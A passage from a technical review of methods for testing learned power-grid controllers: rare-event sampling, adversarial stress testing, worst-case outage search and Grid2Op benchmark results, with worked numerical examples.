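Suppose there are five levels and a run that has reached one has a 0.1 chance of reaching the next, so that p is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With N runs per stage, each fraction has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N, and their product has about 45/N. A relative error of 10%, or a relative variance of 0.01, therefore requires 4,500 runs per stage and 22,500 in total, compared with 10 million for direct simulation. Most of the 22,500 are also only partial runs. The calculation assumes that the chance of reaching the next level is the same from every saved state.

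Wadman, Crommelin and Frank (2013), in *Applying a Splitting Technique to Estimate Electrical Grid Reliability*, tried splitting on a three-node grid with a wind farm, a constant load and a node that balances the two. They estimated the probability that a voltage or current would break its limit within a week, which was about 6 in 100,000. They continued each of six stages until 100 runs had reached the next level, rather than fixing the number of runs per stage, which guarantees that some runs always reach the next level. This took 3,075 runs, while plain simulation would have needed about 250,000 for similar precision.

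Cascades divide naturally into stages because one outage leads to the next. *Splitting Method for Speedy Simulation of Cascading Blackouts* (Kim, Bucklew and Dobson, 2013) used splitting to estimate the distribution of blackout sizes, and reports that it quickly reached large blackouts that other methods could not. Wang and colleagues (2011), whom Wadman and colleagues cite, used splitting to estimate small probabilities of sudden component failures.

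Splitting can also be used on problems that have no course of events to restart. For example, *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (Ansari, Mazhari and colleagues, 2020) estimates the probability that generator failures will leave too little capacity to meet the load a short time ahead. Its levels are imaginary loads that fall step by step from the total capacity to the actual load. At each level, the method makes new samples by randomly changing a surviving combination of generators, accepting only changes that keep the capacity below that level. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) calls this kind of method subset simulation and traces splitting to Kahn and Harris.

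On the same 24-bus system, at a load of 2,850 MW, Ansari and colleagues needed 34,238 evaluations to estimate the probability of a shortage with splitting, compared with 3.25 million with plain simulation. The two estimates differ by 8%, which is within the 10% relative error of the plain one. But one pair of estimates isn't enough to tell how much the splitting result would vary between runs, so the 95-fold reduction may not hold at equal precision. At 3,100 MW, where the probability of a shortage was about 0.5%, splitting took slightly more evaluations than plain simulation (23,000 compared with 21,500).

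### A union of thousands of rare events

A grid can usually fail in many ways, each with a small probability. Adding these probabilities gives the union bound, which is too high because it counts a case twice if two failures happen together. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2018), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, correct the bound by sampling. They pick one failure at random, with a chance proportional to its probability, and draw a case in which that failure happens. They then count the number of failures, S, in that case and multiply the union bound by the average of 1/S over all the cases drawn.

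Suppose two lines each have a 10 in 100,000 chance of overloading, and a 2 in 100,000 chance of overloading together. The union bound is the sum of the two lines' probabilities, 20 in 100,000. One line is overloaded in 80% of the draws and both are in the other 20%, so the average of 1/S, where S is the number of overloaded lines, is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The estimate is 20 × 0.9 = 18 in 100,000, which matches the exact probability that at least one line overloads (10 + 10 − 2 = 18 in 100,000).

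Owen and colleagues tested the method on a model of the Polish grid with 326 uncertain power injections and 5,772 limits on the phase difference between connected buses, which determines the flow between them in the DC approximation. With the loosest limits, they estimated the probability of breaking at least one as 3.7 × 10⁻²³, far too rare an event for plain simulation to observe. The estimate used only 10,000 samples and had a relative standard error of 0.24%.

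The problem was easier than these numbers suggest. The most likely single violation has a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻²³, and the union bound is 4.2 × 10⁻²³, so the answer had to lie in that narrow range before any sampling began. In general, the method guarantees a relative error of at most

√[(J + 1/J − 2) / (4n)]

for J events. For 5,772 events and 10,000 samples that is 38%, however rare the union is.

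The result also assumes that the uncertain injections are jointly Gaussian and that flows are linear. A probability of 3.6 × 10⁻²³ corresponds to a limit 9.8 standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation were 10% larger, the probability would be about 5,000 times as high. Although the estimate is precise for the model, it is almost no guide to how often a real grid would exceed these limits.

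The method works for any list of events, whether or not the distribution is Gaussian, if the tester knows each event's probability and can draw cases in which a given event happens. A tester could list the limits that would break without a controller, draw cases in which at least one of them would break, and run the controller on those cases. The estimated failure probability is the union bound times the average of I/S. If the union bound is 1 in 10,000 and the controller fails in 1 case in 100,000, the relative variance is at most 9/n, and 900 runs give a relative error of 10%.

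### Raising outage rates during a cascade

Guo and colleagues apply importance sampling at each stage of a simulated cascade. They multiply every component's outage probability by a factor η, up to a maximum, and then draw the next outages. The cascade's weight is the product of the weights of its stages. With η = 1.5, ten outages reduce the weight to about (1/1.5)¹⁰ = 0.017.

They tested the method with a simplified version of the OPA cascade model. On a 300-bus grid, 2,000 weighted runs gave nearly the same probabilities as 50,000 plain runs for losses up to 1,000 MW. The plain runs produced no larger losses, while the weighted runs reached 1,400 MW, with an estimated probability of about 10⁻⁸. If only one of the 2,000 runs reaches that size, its weight alone determines the estimate, and the sample may be missing much more likely paths to the same loss.

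The choice of η trades off precision for moderate losses against precision for very large ones. With η = 2, the method found losses above 2,000 MW, with an estimated probability near 10⁻¹⁶, but its estimates for losses below 600 MW became less precise than those from plain simulation. On a model of a Chinese provincial grid with 1,122 buses, the variance of the estimates was 20 times lower than in plain simulation for losses above 3,000 MW, but 39% higher for losses above 1,000 MW. A tester interested in both moderate and very large losses should therefore run the method with more than one value of η. Guo and colleagues left confidence bounds to future work.

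A blackout also depends on how it starts. In *Cascading blackout overall structure and some implications for sampling and mitigation*, Dobson and Newman (2017) separate initiating events from the outages that follow and discuss how to sample the uncertainties. A test campaign that raises only the rates of later outages might still contain too few dangerous initiating events.

### Wrong estimates that look precise

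A campaign can contain many failures and still give a poor estimate. Suppose the tester in the ten-unit example sets the outage probability to 0.8 instead of 0.4. More than 99.9% of the runs now fail, but most have seven or more units out, which almost never happens in reality, so their weights are tiny. About 98% of real failures have exactly four units out, but only 0.55% of the runs do. A campaign of 100 runs has a 58% chance of containing no such run, in which case the estimate averages about one-fortieth of the true probability. One such run is weighted so heavily that it raises the estimate to nearly twice the true value.

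Importance sampling can also miss a failure mode. Suppose customers in the same example also lose power if two particular lines fail together, and each line is out 0.5% of the time. This adds 2.5 in 100,000 to the failure probability. During tuning, perhaps 100 draws count as failures in the first round, and one of these lines could easily be in service in all of them. The cross-entropy formula then sets that line's outage probability to zero, and the method never draws the outage again. The final estimate is about 3 in 100,000 instead of 5.5, yet its standard error is small. Singh and colleagues cite a version with an extra stage that looks for such parameters before tuning begins, and a tester can also set a minimum for every outage probability. Conversely, Wadman and colleagues warn that if many different paths lead to failure, the method may raise all the corresponding probabilities at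 once and increase the variance.

The accuracy of splitting depends on the level function and the time step. On their three-node grid, Wadman and colleagues used the largest of all voltages and currents as the level function, with each scaled so that 0 is normal and 1 is the limit. In theory, the relative error would be at most 25%. It was about 23% with six-minute time steps but 69% with one-hour steps, because the wind could change enough in one step to skip a level. When they measured distance to each limit without rescaling the normal range, the error was 62% even with six-minute steps.

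A level function can also track the wrong risk. If a tester used line loading as the level function to study an overvoltage cascade like the Iberian one, splitting would tend to discard the most dangerous runs as safe, because lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

### Checks and cautious estimates

The simplest check on the weights is the effective number of failures:

(Σw)² / Σw²

where the sums cover the failed runs. In the ten-unit example with an outage probability of 0.4, 280 runs contain about 173 failures, which count as 74. With 0.8, a campaign of 100 runs that misses the four-unit outages has about 100 failures, but they count as only about three, which is a clear warning. The check does not reveal the missing pair of lines, because it uses only the failures in the sample.

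With splitting, the tester can trace the final failures back to the original runs. If they all descend from two of those runs, the estimate depends on those two, even if many copies reached the end.

Repeating the whole procedure, including the tuning, is slower but catches more errors. Wadman and colleagues found the errors in their level function by repeating the estimate 50 to 100 times, and Guo and colleagues used 75 repetitions to compare variances. Repetition also makes speed comparisons fair by showing whether the methods are equally precise. Almada and colleagues report that screening faults with cross-entropy sampling took less time than plain simulation, but caution that this does not establish equal precision.

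A tester can also make failures more common, for instance by raising the load, until plain simulation can estimate their probability, and then compare the two estimates. A method that passes this test may still fail on the harder problem. Owen and colleagues compared their method with one that searches in random directions from the mean. The other method was accurate to many decimal places in two dimensions, but in problems with 20 to 500 dimensions its estimates usually fell below a known lower limit, once by a factor of more than 10³⁰.

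If no sample contains two events at once, their own method returns the union bound, a conservative estimate that can be too high but never too low. The standard error is then zero, which is misleading. This happened on a model of the European grid, where none of the 10,000 samples broke two limits. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of draws could still break two, but this would hardly change the estimate.

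For other kinds of importance sampling, a common precaution is to draw some runs, say 10%, from the original distribution f. No weight can then exceed 10, so the variance is at most about ten times that of plain simulation. The tester can also use an interval that allows for an unseen value at the maximum weight, like the one Tindemans and Strbac developed for lost load. These intervals will be wide, because an unknown failure mode may appear only in the 10% of runs drawn from f. If n runs contain no failure of a kind defined in advance, the 95% bound on its probability is about 30/n. Ruling out a probability above 1 in 100,000 therefore takes 3 million runs, ten times as many as plain simulation.

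It is therefore better to report both an estimate for the known failure modes and an upper bound for all others. Suppose importance sampling puts the probability of the known modes at 1 in 100,000, and 30,000 plain runs contain no failure of any other kind. The other modes could still have a combined probability of up to 1 in 10,000, ten times the estimate for the known ones. More weighted runs of the known modes would not lower that upper bound.

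### Controllers that change their actions abruptly

In most reliability studies, losing more equipment makes failure more likely, and the grid passes through worsening states before it fails. These patterns may not hold with a learned controller, because a small change in its input can switch it from a good action to a bad one.

Suppose a tester tunes importance sampling on the ten-unit grid without a controller, which takes less computation, and then connects one. The controller handles most outages as before but mistakenly cuts off customers when exactly units 3 and 7 are out. This pair of outages occurs 34 times in 100,000, so the true failure probability rises twelvefold. With the outage probability set to 0.4, most runs have three or more units out, and only 0.27% have exactly this pair out. A campaign of 280 such runs has a 47% chance of missing the failure, compared with 3% for 10,000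 plain runs.

Tuning with the controller connected would probably find the pair, since about 67 of the 10,000 draws in the second round would contain it. But the formula would then raise the outage probability of units 3 and 7 to about 0.95 and lower that of the other units to about 0.03, which would make failures with four units out hard to sample. The tester would need a mixture of two distributions, one for each failure mode. Smooth definitions of failure may not help, because a case next to the controller's mistake can look safe.

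Abrupt actions are a bigger problem for splitting. Suppose a controller has two failure modes, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. In one, overloads build up through the five levels of the earlier example. In the other, the grid is below the first level when the controller opens the wrong line and causes an immediate collapse. The first stage of 4,500 runs has a 4% chance of containing such a collapse. In the other 96% of campaigns, the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, half the true value. If a collapse does occur, it adds 1/4,500 to the estimate, which is then about 12 times too high. The average over many campaigns is correct, but a tester normally runs only one. Adding levels would not help, because the immediate collapse would skip those too.

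To restart a run, the tester must also save the controller's memory, such as its past observations or the time since its last action, along with the state of the grid. If the controller and the simulator are both deterministic, with all the random choices made at the start, every copy will repeat the original run. The tester then has to vary the starting conditions, as in subset simulation.

The method of Owen and colleagues handles abrupt actions better because its error bound holds for any pattern of failures among the listed events. But it only draws cases in which at least one of those events happens. If the list contains only limit violations that would occur without the controller, the method will miss every failure that the controller causes on an otherwise healthy grid. The tester has to look for those failures with plain runs or a direct search.

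## Searching for the events that defeat a controller

One plausible failure is enough to show that a controller can fail, and a search aimed at failures can find one in far fewer runs than random simulation. The search targets one fixed version of the controller. Because the search favours dangerous scenarios, the share of runs that fail does not estimate how often the controller would fail in operation.

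### The worst outage as a two-level problem

To find the worst loss of k lines, engineers usually set up a problem with two levels:

max over outages x of [ min over responses y of load lost(x, y) ]

An imaginary attacker chooses which k lines fail, and a defender then adjusts generators and sheds as little load as possible. The attacker is a device for finding the worst case, and the real cause could be a storm. An unrestricted attacker may choose lines at opposite ends of a country that would never fail together. *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems* (2019) therefore limits the attacker to lines that are close together on the map or in the network, after NERC asked in a report for such studies to consider only credible combinations.

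Most versions use DC power flow, which makes the defender's problem linear. Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues kept the AC equations in *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025). They trained a neural network to predict the smallest possible load shedding after each outage, then searched for the outage with the highest prediction. Such a search tends to pick outages whose load shedding the network overestimates, so they also required each candidate to satisfy a relaxed form of the AC equations. On grids of 14 and 118 buses, the results were within 5.8% of those from conventional methods on average, and each search took less than a minute. They excluded outages that split the grid, which can be among the worst.

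The standard problem also assumes that the defender acts before anything else trips. Chio, Sundar and colleagues (2026), in *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures*, added a step in which protection first disconnects every overloaded line. Across 18 test grids and one to eight initial outages, the worst load loss they found was on average 61% higher than in the standard problem at normal load, and 136% higher at heavy load. The choice of lines also changed, and on a 240-bus grid with three initial outages, replacing one line raised the loss from 14.5% to 25.1% of load.

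Chio and colleagues argue that their search keeps the optimality guarantee of the standard method, but they prove only that calculating the extra trips separately leaves the search's bounds unchanged, not that the bounds are correct. In the version used for the experiments, the search assumes that the loss from a new outage is at most the loss from the current one plus the flow on the newly removed lines. Take the earlier four-line grid carrying 600 MW, with no spare generation in the region it supplies, and start the search with the loss of A and C. Line B then carries 400 MW and trips, D can carry only 220 MW, and the region loses 380 MW. Lines A and B now carry nothing, so the search assumes that losing A and B would cut off at most 380 MW. In fact, C and D would both trip, and the region would lose all 600 MW. The outages they found are still severe in their model, but there may be worse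 ones.

### When the response comes from a learned controller

After each outage, a learned controller takes whatever action its neural network produces, rather than solving for the action that minimises load shedding. This makes the inner problem a black box. The tester can run the controller on x and observe the loss C(x), but has no equations that show which line to remove next.

Chio and colleagues' method accepts any deterministic program as the step between the outage and the defender's response. They tried a dynamic simulator, which raised the running time for two outages from four minutes to 1.8 hours. A tester could use the controller as this step, but the perfect defender would still act afterwards and might correct the controller's mistakes.

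The usual alternative is falsification. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes it as a search that runs the system on an input, measures how close the run came to breaking a requirement, and then chooses another input, until it finds a violation or the budget runs out. On a grid, the measure could be the spare capacity on the most heavily loaded line.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak used a language model to choose the inputs in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). The model is given the names of the inputs and outputs, the results so far, and when each run came closest to a violation. This method needed fewer simulations than existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, and on six it typically succeeded at the first attempt. Common sense helps with some of these tasks. For example, full throttle is an obvious first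 guess for making a car exceed a speed limit. None of the benchmarks is a power grid, and a grid controller's mistakes may be harder to guess from the names of lines. In the outage search of Mylonas and colleagues, no language model did as well as a simple ranking.

### Adaptive stress testing

The largest violation may be wildly improbable. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to aircraft collision avoidance, looks for the most likely failure instead. A reinforcement-learning adversary controls the chance events in the simulator and receives this reward:

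- at each step, log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the event it chose
- at the end of a run that fails, a bonus R, which may be zero
- at the end of any other run, −d, where d is the distance from failure

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the adversary earns most from the likeliest.

Suppose that in a storm, lines C and D of the four-line grid each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing per step, and lines A and B each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The controller wrongly opens line A whenever A and B are both loaded above 90%. Failure means losing more than 100 MW, R is zero, and d is the spare capacity on the most heavily loaded line, in percentage points. We leave out the small contribution of lines that stay in service.

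| Events | Result | Sum of log p | Final term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Survives, highest loading 62.5% | 0 | −37.5 | −37.5 |
| C fails | Survives, highest loading 75% | −4.6 | −25 | −29.6 |
| C fails, then D | Controller opens A, and B trips | −9.2 | 0 | −9.2 |
| A and B fail together | Controller has to shed load | −13.8 | 0 | −13.8 |

The adversary learns to remove C and then D. This sequence exposes the flaw and is 100 times as likely as losing A and B together. The result depends on the scale of d. If the tester measured spare capacity as a fraction, the run with no events would score −0.375, and the adversary would learn to do nothing.

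Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while plain simulation found none with the same computing time. In three-aircraft encounters it found 25, including some in which all three aircraft received the same instruction to climb. The developers already knew of that fault, which is good evidence that the method finds real faults.

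Later work changed both the adversary and the reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the original tree search, and did so more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) added severity to the reward, which a grid test would also need to distinguish a blackout in one town from a nationwide blackout.

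The single most likely sequence of events that causes a failure may not belong to the most likely kind of failure. Suppose a controller makes one mistake only after one exact sequence, which has a probability of 1 in a million, and makes another after any of 10,000 sequences, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. The second mistake is 100 times as likely overall, but the adversary would report the first.

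### A learned adversary against grid controllers

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained adversaries to disconnect lines in Grid2Op. The adversaries attacked two controllers that had won competitions in 2020, at most once every 50 steps (about four hours). One of these controllers completed all 864 steps when it was not attacked. It lasted 104 steps on average when lines were disconnected at random, and seven steps (35 minutes) against the learned adversary.

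The adversary's reward was the negative of the controller's, with no term for likelihood. The attacks therefore show which outages defeat the controller and when, but a tester would have to work out separately whether a storm or equipment fault could plausibly cause those outages.

An adversary can also simulate sensor faults or tampering by disturbing the controller's measurements instead of the equipment. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a grid controller survived about 95% as long under one kind of random disturbance as it did without the disturbance.

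### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

A reliable controller rarely fails, which leaves little data to guide a search for its failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore used data from training, when earlier versions of the same program failed much more often. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions from their usual distribution and ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.

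A search using a trained predictor took 33 runs to find a fall for a typical humanoid controller, compared with 110,000 runs for random testing. Random testing would have taken about 77 hours, while the search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. In a driving simulator, the search reduced the number of runs from about 1,000 to five.

The predictor can also help estimate the failure probability. If f(x) is the predicted chance of failure from starting condition x, the tester accepts each randomly drawn x with probability √f(x) and corrects the result with importance weights. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as f is never zero where failures can occur. This method needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of 3 of the true probability with 95% confidence.

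The method relies on the final controller failing in ways related to its earlier versions. An early grid controller might fail because it ignores overloads, and the final one because it opens the wrong line on a lightly loaded grid. The predictor would then rate the final controller's dangerous cases as safe, and a test campaign of practical size could miss them. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain simulation, which at worst doubles the work.

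### Turning an adversary into a sampling distribution

*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, NASA, 2023) uses the adversary from a stress test to estimate a failure probability. At each step, the method draws the disturbance from its usual distribution with probability ε, and otherwise from a copy of that distribution shifted towards the adversary's choice. Importance weights correct the estimate for the shift.

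In a simple runway example with a known failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, the estimate after 25,000 training runs and 10 million samples was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Plain simulation would need about 14 trillion runs for similar precision. When the adversary was applied to a collision-avoidance system for small drones, 97% of attempts produced a failure.

The weights can still become very large. If a tester draws one run in ten entirely from the normal distribution, as described earlier, no weight exceeds 10. Here the mixing happens at every step, so with ε = 0.1 the limit is 10 for one step and 10¹⁰ for ten. Lipkis and Agogino propose avoiding this instability by starting a Markov chain from the failures the adversary finds. The chain makes small random changes to these failures to generate more. The shift suits continuous quantities such as wind speed, so for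 line outages on a grid, the tester would also have to replace it with higher outage probabilities for the lines the adversary selects.

Recent work uses diffusion models for the same purpose. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains one to generate the sensor errors that lead to collisions at an intersection. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that steering a diffusion model with a score raises the share of failures only if failures receive higher scores than other runs. The method also assumes that the model can already generate the rare cases, which is hard to ensure when the training data contain few of them.

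### Events that no controller could survive

An adversary may find an event that would defeat any controller. When lines A and B fail together in the four-line example, even the best controller has to shed 140 MW. If failure means losing more than 100 MW, this event exposes a weakness in the grid, not in the controller. A better target for the search is the avoidable loss:

avoidable loss = C(x) − C*(x)

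where C*(x) is the smallest loss that any controller could achieve with the same measurements, actions and time. If the tested controller loses all 600 MW, 460 MW of that was avoidable.

Calculating C* exactly is usually impractical, but a tester can often settle individual cases. A failure was avoidable if an optimiser or a human operator, without knowing future events, finds a response that keeps the loss below the limit. Proving that a failure was unavoidable is harder, because the tester has to show that the loss exceeds the limit even in a simplified problem that allows everything the controller could do. The standard two-level problem does not provide this proof for a controller that can switch lines, because the defender in that problem can only adjust generators and shed load.

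A strong comparison program is a practical substitute. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) compares learned controllers with a greedy program that simulates the available actions and picks the one with the best immediate result. On a grid with 36 substations, the greedy program earned an average reward of 158,549, compared with 120,541 for a standard learned controller, but took 184 milliseconds per decision instead of 4. An event that defeats both may still be survivable, because an action with the best immediate result can cause trouble an hour later.

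Lee and colleagues' differential version of the search runs two simulators side by side and rewards the adversary when the tested system fails but a baseline does not. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths that led to a near-collision under ACAS X but not under the older system. A grid tester could use the operators' existing rules as the baseline.

Pan and colleagues excluded attacks on lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, but did not compare the controllers' responses to the remaining attacks with the best possible ones. An adversary trained against one controller also cut another's survival from 451 to 98 steps. They conclude that the adversary had learned which lines are critical, but some of its attacks may have been unsurvivable for any controller. After training against a learned adversary, one controller lasted 333 steps instead of 46, so at least part of the damage was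 avoidable.

### Repeated weaknesses and failed searches

An adversary gains little from searching for new weaknesses once it has found one. The 28 paths that Lee and colleagues found came from only ten starting situations, so they may represent few distinct weaknesses. A tester can group similar failures, exclude or penalise those already found, and search again from different starting points.

Training a controller against one adversary can make it seem safer than it is. In *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) search for the worst outages at many operating points and train a controller to handle them. Testing that controller with the same search, like replaying old failures, would reveal little about new ones. A controller can even exploit a fixed adversary's rules. The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues did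 this by keeping lines open to cancel attacks.

If a search finds no failures, the controller may be safe or the search may be poor. Lee and colleagues could not tell which was true for the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found no near-collision. Pan and colleagues trained one adversary against a weak controller, and it then searched poorly against a competition winner. The winner survived its attacks for 444 steps, whereas random disconnections defeated the winner's design after about 55 steps in the study's main comparison.

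The rule of three does not apply to an adversarial search, because the search does not draw scenarios at random from the specified distribution. Even 30,000 runs without a failure would give no upper bound on the failure probability.

A tester can instead estimate how often the search finds faults by planting known ones in copies of the controller. If the search finds 18 of 20, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 68% to 99%. This estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, and engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

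## What tests of learned controllers have found

The best-known tests of learned grid controllers run a controller through a fixed set of simulated weeks or months in Grid2Op and record how long the grid stays up. These tests use neither adversarial search nor rare-event sampling.

### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions in 2019. The first used an older simulator, and the later ones used Grid2Op. The task grew harder over time, according to Van der Sar and colleagues.

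| Competition | Substations | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Line switching and substation splitting only |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance |
| Summer 2020, robustness | 36 | An opponent that disconnects lines |
| Summer 2020, adaptability | 118 | Renewable share rising from 10% to 30% |
| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator |
| 2022 and 2023 | 118 | 40% renewables, batteries |

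The load and generation series are realistic but synthetic. Outages come from overloads that trip lines, from the opponent, and from planned maintenance, which the controller can see in advance.

The 2020 competitions introduced the scale from −100 to 100 described earlier. A controller scores 80 for safely completing a scenario and 100 if it also minimises energy losses. In 2021, entrants earned extra points if their controller raised an alarm shortly before it failed, and more if it identified the right part of the grid.

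Programs without a learned policy did well. Whenever a line was in danger, the 2021 runner-up simulated 208 possible actions and took the best one. In 2022, the second- and third-place entries also searched for actions instead of learning them. A learned controller therefore has to beat a simple search as well as a controller that does nothing.

### What survival time measures

Most studies report survival time, the share of an episode's time steps that pass before the grid fails. On the 14-bus grid, an episode has 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks.

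An average survival of 90% means that at least 10% of the runs failed, because a failed run can lose at most its whole length. It could also mean that every run failed on the 26th day. Survival time therefore gives only a lower limit on the failure rate, and studies that also report the share of completed runs are much more useful to a tester.

Survival time also ignores how close the grid came to failing. A controller could complete a month even if, for most of it, losing one more line would have caused a blackout. Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, write that Grid2Op ends an episode if the grid violates the N-1 criterion. Van der Sar and colleagues instead describe the standard rules as N-0, meaning the grid only has to survive in its present state. The benchmark rules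 given earlier contain no N-1 check, which fits the second description.

### Training with and without an opponent

Van der Sar and colleagues trained controllers on the 14-bus grid with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained some controllers with an opponent and some without, using five random seeds for each, and tested both kinds with and without an opponent. They used 80% of the scenarios for training and kept 10%, about 100 scenarios, for the final comparison.

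| Training | Tested without opponent | Tested with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Without opponent | 87.3% of steps, 78.6% of episodes completed | 4.7% of steps, no episodes completed |
| With opponent | 57.9% of steps, 35.4% of episodes completed | 5.7% of steps, no episodes completed |

Controllers trained with an opponent survived about 39 hours under attack, compared with about 32 hours for those trained without one, but they performed much worse in ordinary operation. The two groups also used different training settings, so the opponent may not explain the whole difference.

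The researchers then combined the design choices that had worked best. Without an opponent, the combined controller completed 94.0% of episodes. If a controller completes 94 of 100 independent scenarios, the 95% interval is 87% to 98%. The true completion rate is probably somewhat lower than 94%, because the researchers tested the final design on the same scenarios they had used to choose it.

With an opponent, the combined controller survived 8.6% of steps, or about 58 hours, and again completed no episodes. By the rule of three, its chance of completing an episode is at most about 3%. It survived longer than the standard design did after equally long training, but it spent 1.29% of its steps with an overloaded line, compared with 0.68% for the standard design.

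Some of these failures may have been unavoidable. Another team found that the 14-bus grid becomes almost inoperable when certain lines are out, so it let its opponent attack only some of the lines. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest repeating their tests with a more balanced opponent. But a greedy program did better than their learned controllers, so part of the loss was avoidable.

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about opponents on a grid with five substations. They used 20 one-week scenarios and kept two for testing. For each scenario, they measured how much training a controller needed before it completed the week and continued to do so in every later check. For the two test weeks, controllers that represented the grid as a graph needed about 0.12 million training steps when trained with an opponent and 0.8 to 1.6 million when trained without one.

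All five repetitions of the opponent-trained graph controllers learned to complete both test weeks. But two successes in two independent weeks leave a 95% upper bound of 78% on the probability of failing a week, and repeating the training does not add new weeks. These tests also ran without an opponent, so they show faster learning of ordinary operation but not better handling of outages. The researchers also removed the usual limits on how many lines and substations a controller may change at once, which made the task easier than the standard one. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the 14-bus study, which used a larger grid and stricter rules.

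### Larger grids

*RL2Grid* offers 39 standard tasks on seven versions of Grid2Op's grids. Marchesini and colleagues trained three common algorithms, with and without simple rules such as "do nothing while all lines are below 95% of their limits". For each grid, the table gives the best average survival over a month when the controller could choose among 50 topology actions. All four grids in the table include planned maintenance.

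| Grid | Opponent | Best survival |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | No | 99% |
| 36 buses | Yes | 29% |
| 118 buses | No | 19% |
| 118 buses, with batteries | Yes | 28% |

On the largest grids, survival was higher with an opponent than without one. The two versions also differ in their loads and batteries, so this does not show that attacks help. The controllers could not keep these grids running for a month even without unexpected line disconnections, so low survival on a large grid is weak evidence of how well they handle outages.

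These figures are averages over five training runs, taken after learning had levelled off. They are not counts of failures on new scenarios and do not support a confidence interval for the failure probability. Still, by the argument above, a survival of 28% means at least 72% of the episodes failed. Each training run was limited to 48 hours of computing time, so longer training might improve the results.

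Marchesini and colleagues also tried to make a controller safer on the 14-bus grid by penalising it during training for losing load, splitting the grid or overloading lines beyond a set total. It controlled the grid poorly and overloaded lines more than the controllers trained without these constraints. Including a safety rule in the training objective therefore does not show that the trained controller will obey it.

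### Planning ahead on the 14-bus grid

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapts AlphaZero, a method developed for board games, to grid control. When a line comes close to its limit, the program simulates many possible sequences of actions and looks for those that keep the grid running longest. A neural network learns from the results of these searches.

Their best version survived 98.43% of steps, compared with 91.8% when they ran van der Sar and colleagues' combined controller. Van der Sar and colleagues had reported 96.9% for that controller, so the advantage may be closer to 1.5 percentage points than to 6.6.

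The test used the grid from the first competition, which had no opponent. It therefore shows how well the controller handles congestion from changing load and generation, but not how it responds to sudden outages.

Zetto and colleagues say they measured performance on a held-out tenth of the 1,004 scenarios, but in the caption of their results table they label these 101 scenarios as training data. The 98.43% figure is also too optimistic because it averages the highest point reached in each of four training runs.

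The number of completed episodes is not reported. At least 1.6% of the four-week episodes must have failed, and if failed episodes lasted two weeks on average, about 3% failed. Three failures in 101 independent scenarios would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 8.4% for the failure rate per episode.

A version that searched without guidance from a learned network survived 7,220 steps, compared with 7,250 for the original design. Zetto and colleagues suggest that search and physical rules may matter more for grid control than the learned policy. If so, the accuracy of the simulator used for the search is critical, and tests run in that same simulator cannot measure it.

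### A frequency controller and 19 unsolved outages

Grid2Op balances generation and load itself, so a frequency controller needs a different test. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) built a frequency controller for a 140-bus model of the north-eastern North American grid. The controller uses a decision transformer, a neural network that predicts the next action from recent states, recent actions and a target for future reward. It was trained on 12 hours of simulated operation by a conventional controller, with random variations added.

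Two checks screen each proposed action. The first estimates the resulting line flows, and the second uses a simplified model to predict the frequency over the next second. If an action fails either check, the conventional controller takes over for that step.

Shamseldein tested the loss of each of the 20 most heavily loaded lines and each of the 20 largest generators. All 20 generator cases had a power-flow solution, but only one of the line cases did. In the 21 solved cases, the frequency stayed at 60 hertz and the checks rejected about 1% of the proposals.

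He attributes the 19 unsolved cases to the solver and to a grid model with narrow voltage margins. But he also describes them as voltage collapses, and if the voltage did collapse, they are the most dangerous cases in the test. The controller's failure rate on line outages ranges from 0% to 95%, depending on how a tester counts these cases. Rerunning them from different starting points and at lower load, as described earlier, would help show which have no solution.

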